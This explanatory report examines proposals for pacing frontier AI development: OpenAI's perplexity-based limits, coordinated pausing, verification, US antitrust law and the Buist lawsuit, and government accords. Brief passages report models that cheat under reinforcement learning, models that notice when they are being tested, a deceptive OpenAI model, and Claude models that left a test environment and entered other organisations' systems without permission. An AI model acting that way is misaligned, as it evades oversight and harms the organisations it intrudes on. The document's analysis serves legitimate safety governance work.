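In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit that all the companies could share, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A score of 2 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) is the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

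Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit until people had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Later limits would follow in the same way. Pachocki expected more transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be.

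Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

Perplexity has remained useful as a yardstick while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also works regardless of how much of the research AI does, which would matter if a company automated most of its laboratory. OpenAI took a small risk by publishing its perplexity scores. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*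 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Companies that want to agree on a limit in that range may not have long to negotiate.

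The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, which is a reason for caution about a limit that depends on the second decimal place.

### The dispute over perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

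Kaplan's most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and this doesn't affect the score. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Similarly, Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

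A perplexity limit could even make development less safe, because it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then probably build a smarter one despite the limit. If this is right, the limit alone would not prevent the outcome both companies say they fear most.

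Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does appear. An auditor would spot this immediately, but subtler versions might be much harder to detect.

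Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable either, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. The first has a loss of 0.69 per token and the second 0.50. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that it was easy to adjust for the difference. They seem to be right, since a referee could divide the loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could assemble a shared set of test texts without much trouble.

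A harder problem is that companies' researchers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held and save them for later. If somebody then lifted the limit, broke it or stole the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. This would make a limit harmful only if the harm from faster progress later outweighed the benefit of the time gained now.

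They favour the proposal on balance, as long as a reasonable third party decides whether companies are complying. They would like it much better if it also restricted the search for new training methods.

### What the rivals had agreed by early December

By early December the four companies had said a good deal more than they had agreed.

| Company | Said | Did alone | Agreed with rivals on pace |
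|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would slow or pause if others verifiably did, and wants laws on pace | Delayed pretraining, began a trial of 14-day waits, brought in evaluators, published its loss curve | Nothing public |
| OpenAI | Wants common limits based on perplexity and other measurements | Shelved GPT-6.1, paused some training and testing, brought in evaluators, published its perplexity scores | Nothing public |
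| Google DeepMind | Hassabis backed the September essay | No announced slowdown | Nothing public |
| SpaceXAI | Musk backed the September essay | No announced slowdown | Nothing public |

The White House accord is the closest thing to an agreement. Altman says the companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety, but a company can follow good practices and still develop AI as fast as it likes. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged valuable information when they published their loss curves within about two weeks of each other. But if the race models are right, rivals who see how close they are can end up competing harder.

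### Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of GovAI, had described in 2023 how rivals might stop together. Their scheme, which they called coordinated pausing, has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
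4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 looks like part of the second step. There is no public record of the third step, in which rivals pause related work, either when OpenAI shelved the model or after the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, which is close to the reasoning behind the third step. But when Anthropic delayed its own training two months later, it said explicitly that no incident was responsible.

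Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause when a test reveals a danger, but Pachocki would have them pause at an agreed level of ability even if every test had gone well. Pausing at an agreed level may stop a harmless model, but it offers some protection if the tests stop working, and Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause.

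| Version | Why a developer would pause | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | OpenAI's shelved release and Anthropic's delay |
| Agreement | It has promised the other developers | OpenAI's common limits, which have no terms yet |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everybody's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither has publicly agreed to pause if METR objects |
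| Law | The law requires tests, and a pause after a failure | The legislation that Amodei proposes |

Developers would soon disagree about whether a model had really failed the test and which of a rival's projects counted as related work. The company whose model failed would want a broad definition of related work, so that its competitors had to stop as well, and the competitors would want a narrow one. In the voluntary version, nobody has the authority to settle these disputes. Parties to an agreement would presumably need an arbitrator or a court. A shared auditor could make many of the decisions itself, and under a law, a regulator or judge would decide.

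Ending a pause may be harder than starting one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even when it is safe. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models' alignment to become less reliable as the models improve. A company that agreed to pause until it met a safety threshold might therefore not know whether the pause would last three months or ten years. A fixed delay like Anthropic's is much easier to accept, but it can run out before the safety work has succeeded.

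### What someone would have to verify

**Training runs.** To check a perplexity limit, an outsider would run each company's newest pretrained model on text that was not in its training data. The score is easy to calculate, but a company could hand over a weakened model or not mention its best one. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any abilities that the company had hidden. They admit that some cases would still be unclear. For example, if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once, auditors might not be able to tell whether it was trying to evade the limit or trying out a better method.

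**Computing power.** Chips are easier to count, since they are expensive and the leading developers rent many of them from other companies. But the size of a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, which is below the threshold in California and New York law. Outsiders had typically overestimated these figures. An inspector who looked only for enormous training runs could have missed some of the year's most important models.

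Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on what a company uses its chips for, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic has published a first set of figures for itself. Lifland and colleagues prefer a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research to a limit on what models can do. Such a cap would require figures like these, which are self-reported for now.

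Outsiders know least about how companies use their own models. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

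The evidence most likely to convince OpenAI that Anthropic had slowed down may also be the most likely to help OpenAI catch up, which is an obstacle to any agreement on pace. An evaluator working inside both companies could tell each whether the other had slowed down, but each would have to accept conclusions it couldn't check. METR did at least keep the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

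Checks would also have to be fast. At OpenAI's recent rate of progress, a company could go from 0.70 to 0.68 between two quarterly inspections. To check compliance with a 14-day waiting period, evaluators would need records within days of which model did which piece of research. Employee-like access might make that possible, though at present only at companies that choose to grant it.

### Marketing, incumbents and missing terms

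Karpf agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous, but asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even a sincere warning is useful publicity for a company in that position, because saying that AI may soon be too powerful to control also tells investors how powerful its products are.

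The decisions to hold models back are harder to dismiss as marketing than the essays are. OpenAI gave up a month or so of sales when it shelved GPT-6.1, and a report that its new model was deceptive must have been bad publicity. Amodei also partly answers the complaint about self-regulation in his November essay, where he calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. Both positions are the opposite of what a company would have asked for if it only wanted protection from lawsuits.

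Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies are shaping regulation to suit themselves. The criticism fits the compulsory tests and resident evaluators best, because a start-up would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for them. A limit on capability would be a poor choice for incumbents who wanted to protect their position, because it stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. If the American companies had stopped advancing for three months from early December, Moonshot, which was 93 days behind, could have roughly drawn level.

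The complaint that nothing is binding is harder to answer. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but without those terms nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word. Larsen and colleagues are more willing to start with a rough standard that companies could improve later, although they accept that it might crowd out better ones.

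Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages rivals to copy its speed along with its safety practices, and that those practices are still badly inadequate. Davidmanheim wants all training to stop until the companies agree on rules. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seriously attempt an international deal. If the deal failed, they would want the work to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists as its first option a compulsory temporary pause, covering internal models too, that the American government could impose now with very little preparation.

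Amodei replies that a pause would delay the benefits of powerful AI and risk letting authoritarian states build it first, and that careful companies can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland and colleagues doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If they are right, a 90-day wait is far too short, and so is the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September.

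## What antitrust law allows

Even if the developers agreed on how long to slow down, American law might forbid the agreement. Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing, and competition drives the race. A developer can legally slow down alone, but if rivals agree to slow down together, a court could treat them much like companies that fix prices.

### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

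Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

The agreement needn't be in writing. A shared understanding is enough, and it can be illegal even if the companies never act on it. But the Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that similar behaviour alone doesn't establish an agreement. Suppose Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, and OpenAI reads about it and independently decides to do the same. That is probably lawful, even if Anthropic hoped for this response. If the two chief executives had settled on six weeks over the phone, they would have made an agreement.

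Courts consider a few kinds of agreement illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons for making them. The main examples are fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can then argue that it also helps competition. The plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

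Whether antitrust law allows a joint pause depends largely on which test a court applies. Under the per se rule, a judge wouldn't consider evidence that the pause made AI safer.

Courts sometimes use the rule of reason even for agreements that restrict output. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court did so for limits on televised college football, because competing teams have to agree on some rules for the sport to exist. The NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the limits, still lost. A pause in AI development would also be new to courts, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that they may hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience of.

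The Justice Department and the FTC enforce these rules, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual damages. So a sympathetic president can't remove the legal risk by telling federal agencies not to act.

### How the law applies to the five forms of cooperation

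Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. The risk grows as companies move from exchanging information to limiting what they build.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Joint evaluations | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Learning a rival's plans from its unreleased models |
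| Common standards | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Choosing a standard mainly to keep competitors out |
| Limits on pace | Possibly per se illegal | Agreeing on a maximum capability or a release date |
| Verified pause | Highest risk of being per se illegal | Signing a contract to stop development |

A warning about a new jailbreak reveals little to competitors about a company's prices or products. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant safety research. The exemption fits a warning about hackers better than a finding that some training method makes models deceptive.

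In the same article, Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. This is possible, but the companies also had obvious commercial reasons to hide their unreleased models from each other.

Courts treat price fixing and market division as per se illegal, even when the companies have good intentions. Anthropic and Google would be fixing prices if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that they could afford more safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic would be dividing the market if they agreed that OpenAI would take business customers and Anthropic would take consumers to avoid duplicating safety work.

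Pauses are harder to classify. A court could see a pause as a restriction on output because companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The companies could reply that they were still selling their existing models to anyone who wanted them. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit would raise the same question, since companies would be agreeing on how good a product could become.

The four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme carry very different antitrust risks. If developers pause voluntarily, without an understanding between them, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with each other to pause, they risk per se condemnation. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, they have a better defence, particularly if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests. But one developer's failed test would oblige its rivals to stop, so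 a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI could break the law by keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing without the other project's consent, but it would need that consent to assist. Felstead argues that this might amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

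### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

In a prisoner's dilemma, developers need a way to detect and punish cheating. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove an agreement:

- **Commitment:** a written promise to stop sets out the terms of the agreement.
- **Notice:** messages that tell rivals when to pause show that the companies coordinated.
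- **Verification:** inspection reports show what each company had promised and whether it complied.
- **Penalties:** a company would hardly accept a punishment for breaking a promise it had never made.

A vague understanding between chief executives would leave less evidence, but it would also do less to stop the race, because neither company would know exactly what the other had promised or be able to punish a breach. Lawyers trying to reduce the legal risk might remove the terms that safety researchers consider essential.

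Developers could try to slow down together without an agreement. Each could publish what it was doing, let its own evaluators confirm it, and copy any rival that slowed down. This resembles the copying strategy that did well in the longer simulated races, and a court might see it as lawful parallel behaviour. It would work poorly if the companies disagreed about what counted as slowing down, because discussing the disagreement would bring them closer to an agreement.

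Anthropic's statement that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same is a borderline case. On its own, the statement describes Anthropic's policy. But if OpenAI responded by pausing, a plaintiff could describe the statement as an offer and the pause as acceptance.

### The engineers who pleaded safety

A joint pause could also fail under the rule of reason, because American courts may not accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. The most important precedent is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to cheaper and worse work, which "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare".

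The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, so companies couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was bad in their industry. If they wanted an exception, they had to ask Congress for one.

AI developers would have to make a very similar argument, that competition leads them to neglect safety. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with them because the potential harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

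The scale of the danger is a better reason to treat AI differently. Engineers have some reason to be careful because the victims of a collapsed bridge can sue. A developer that caused a global catastrophe couldn't pay for the damage, and there might be no functioning court to order it to pay. A pause could also be much narrower than the engineers' rule, which restricted price bidding on safe projects as well as dangerous ones. Developers could stop only the work connected to a failed test and restart it once they had fixed the problem.

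Companies might do better to argue that safety helps them compete. If hospitals refuse to buy AI models that nobody has tested independently, a common test could bring more customers into the market. This is a conventional argument under the rule of reason, and it suits joint evaluations and common standards well. It is much less convincing for a two-year pause, which would leave customers waiting for products they might otherwise have had.

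European law may leave more room for safety agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient machines, partly because it would benefit the environment. That is a fairly close precedent for rivals withholding a harmful product, although the buyers also saved money on electricity. The Commission's separate exemption for joint research is less useful for a pause because it doesn't cover agreements to limit output. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban and exemptions.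 In 2023 the British competition regulator published guidance that was relatively lenient towards agreements to fight climate change, and it could do the same for AI safety. American developers that sell in these markets would have to follow European and British rules as well as their own.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei published the September essay on pacing, four chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They filed the case, Buist v. Anthropic, in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

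The plaintiffs say the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a paid subscription less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs' case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint cites no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other leaders' replies as the acceptance, and OpenAI's later statement about its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the confirmation.

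The plaintiffs also cite the companies' comments about antitrust law as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the American government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's response that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs say Amodei's request shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision to go ahead shows intent.

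Amodei's request is weak evidence of guilt, because a cautious company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its plans were lawful. If courts counted such requests against companies, fewer would ask. Altman's comment is also ambiguous, since "providing this confidence" could mean showing that OpenAI's own safety work was good enough.

The plaintiffs object mainly to the companies deciding together to slow down for safety, without any public authority. As So (2026) reports in *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*, they accept that each company may slow down if it decides independently. They also don't object to the companies requesting regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nor do they accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

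The hardest part of the case will probably be proving an agreement, since praise for an essay isn't a commitment and the companies published no terms. The weeks of talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are better evidence, but they may have been about safety practices that wouldn't slow anyone down. The case against SpaceXAI looks even weaker, because OpenAI didn't mention it as taking part in those talks.

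The plaintiffs also cite the July staff letter's remark about competitive pressure. But the signatories asked for government action, so the letter is weak evidence that their employers had made a private deal.

The measures the companies took afterwards differed in kind and length, and Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI announced no slowdown. This suggests that the companies decided separately, but it doesn't rule out an illegal agreement, since an agreement could be illegal even if nobody kept to it.

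The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. They sued less than a week after the essay, before any slowdown could have much affected the products they used. An expert calculating damages would have to estimate how good ChatGPT or Claude would have been if the companies had not coordinated. The damages could still be large. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million.

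The court had apparently not ruled on these questions by early December. Even a weak case could discourage cooperation if it gets past the early stages, because the plaintiffs could then demand the companies' private messages about their safety talks. The companies' lawyers will consider this when they advise on new talks.

### Guidance, exemptions and a duty to pause

Lawyers and companies have proposed several ways to reduce the risk. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would protect a joint pause and whether they would stop private lawsuits.

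| Proposal | Who would have to act | Would it protect a joint pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Possibly, from federal enforcement | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | Possibly, from federal enforcement | No |
| Wider research law | Congress | Partly, if Congress included pauses | No, but it could limit damages |
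| Exemption for sharing information about AI risks | Congress | Probably not | Yes, for the sharing |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes | Largely |

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on when competitors could work together. These included "safety zones" for low-risk projects, such as those whose participants had a combined market share of 20% or less, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. Felstead thinks these zones wouldn't help frontier developers much, since they have few rivals, but new guidelines could include a safe harbour for AI safety research.

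The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they began a joint inquiry into replacing them, and they later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave information sharing as one example. Several respondents raised AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when the inquiry began, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, which makes new ones more likely.

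**Business review letters.** Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can answer that it has no present intention of suing, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that companies haven't asked because they fear the third answer, which would leave them just as uncertain after drawing attention to the plan. The department could also change its mind after giving a favourable answer.

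A wider law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) of 1993, already protects some joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and organisations that set standards under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce them from $720 million to $240 million in the example above. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably use this law for a contract to design safety tests together.

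The NCRPA doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead thinks a pause would fall outside it. Congress could add an exception for pauses that reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Felstead would require the process to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. But the rule of reason would still apply, so the companies would have to deal with the Professional Engineers precedent.

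The Law Reform Institute has drafted an antitrust exemption, based on the cybersecurity exemption, for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate the risks of frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would make warnings and joint tests much safer legally, but its wording doesn't obviously cover a promise to stop training.

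The waiver that Amodei requested was also limited, since it covered only conversations. An agency could promise not to sue over them, but it couldn't make that promise on behalf of the Buist plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Someone would have to argue that slowing AI development was part of national defence.

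A law requiring developers to pause at specified danger thresholds would give them the clearest protection from antitrust liability. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. A voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord gives weaker protection because companies remain free to refuse.

### Useful certainty or a shelter for a cartel?

Supporters of new rules argue that legal uncertainty is harmful even when companies would eventually win in court. A legal department must consider years of litigation, triple damages and follow-on lawsuits, while the benefits of cooperation go mostly to people outside the company. In 2024, Anthropic told the US government that it wanted clearer rules on how AI companies could work together on safety.

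The evidence that antitrust law has prevented useful cooperation is modest. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the Frontier Model Forum wrote antitrust safeguards into its information-sharing rules, and three developers held safety talks in 2026 without a waiver. The Forum's agreement took about a year, which suggests that legal concerns can slow cooperation. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the problem, because an exemption would be valuable and blaming the law is easier than admitting that they don't want to cooperate.

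Most of the antitrust experts who responded anonymously to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that limited competition. A third cited *Professional Engineers* and argued that courts and agencies shouldn't weigh lost competition against safety, because this could lead them to consider many other social and economic goals. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't publish a count, so these responses are more useful for their arguments than as a survey of expert opinion.

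Some critics are more suspicious of the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) also reports that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

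The fear of a cartel is reasonable. A joint pause could let four companies spend less on research while charging the same subscription prices, and they could use a safety standard to keep smaller competitors out. This is a stronger objection to a broad exemption than to guidance on sharing jailbreaks or testing each other's models. The agencies could say which technical information companies may exchange and still prosecute them for discussing prices.

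Guidance is unlikely to be enough for a binding pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue and the main precedent favours them. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of this problem, and people on different sides of the exemption debate find it acceptable. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, one of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation to any exemption, and the Buist plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for such a duty. Congress had several AI bills pending in early December but had passed none.

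## How far governments can reach, and the developers outside

A legal duty to pause needs a government that can impose it on every developer that matters. The second reason for hope in the surveys was that most of the projects they covered were in the United States and allied countries. This still holds for the three leading developers, which all belong to American companies, but most of the developers a few months behind them are Chinese.

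### What a shared legal system adds

A government can get rival developers to meet. Altman and Amodei may distrust each other, but neither looks weak for accepting a president's invitation. A government can also impose rules on every developer from the same day, so that none has to take precautions before its rivals do. Its inspectors can demand records that a company would never show a competitor. It can fine companies that cheat, which matters most if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

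Inspection is more practical when there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier labs, a government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. But a testing requirement would be weak if the agency behind it lacked the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In the United States, that agency would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department.

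In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Four months earlier, it had punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. Developers under the same government therefore all face the risk that it will penalise the more careful one.

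### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to say which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so.

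METR's list of published safety policies includes 12 of the 20 companies that promised to publish one. None of the three Chinese signatories is on the list, and xAI had only a draft by the deadline.

The promise to stop looks weaker than it did in 2024. OpenAI has made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals', and Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Both companies gave reasons, but both changes are hard to reconcile with the commitments they signed in Seoul. No government has penalised them, because the commitments contain no penalties. When 60 British politicians accused Google in 2025 of breaking its transparency promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

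Later summits didn't add any enforcement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes how international meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. It also describes a consensus forming around the Seoul summit's central idea, that developers should write, publish and follow a safety policy. California, New York and the European Union have all put versions of this into law. The voluntary promise may have helped by showing lawmakers what companies were already willing to do.

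### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The name is misleading, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

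1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems. Three of the six signatories had recently reported problems with this. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

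The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to carry out the accord, and the task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it agreed on dates with the six companies, and Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

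| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

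The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

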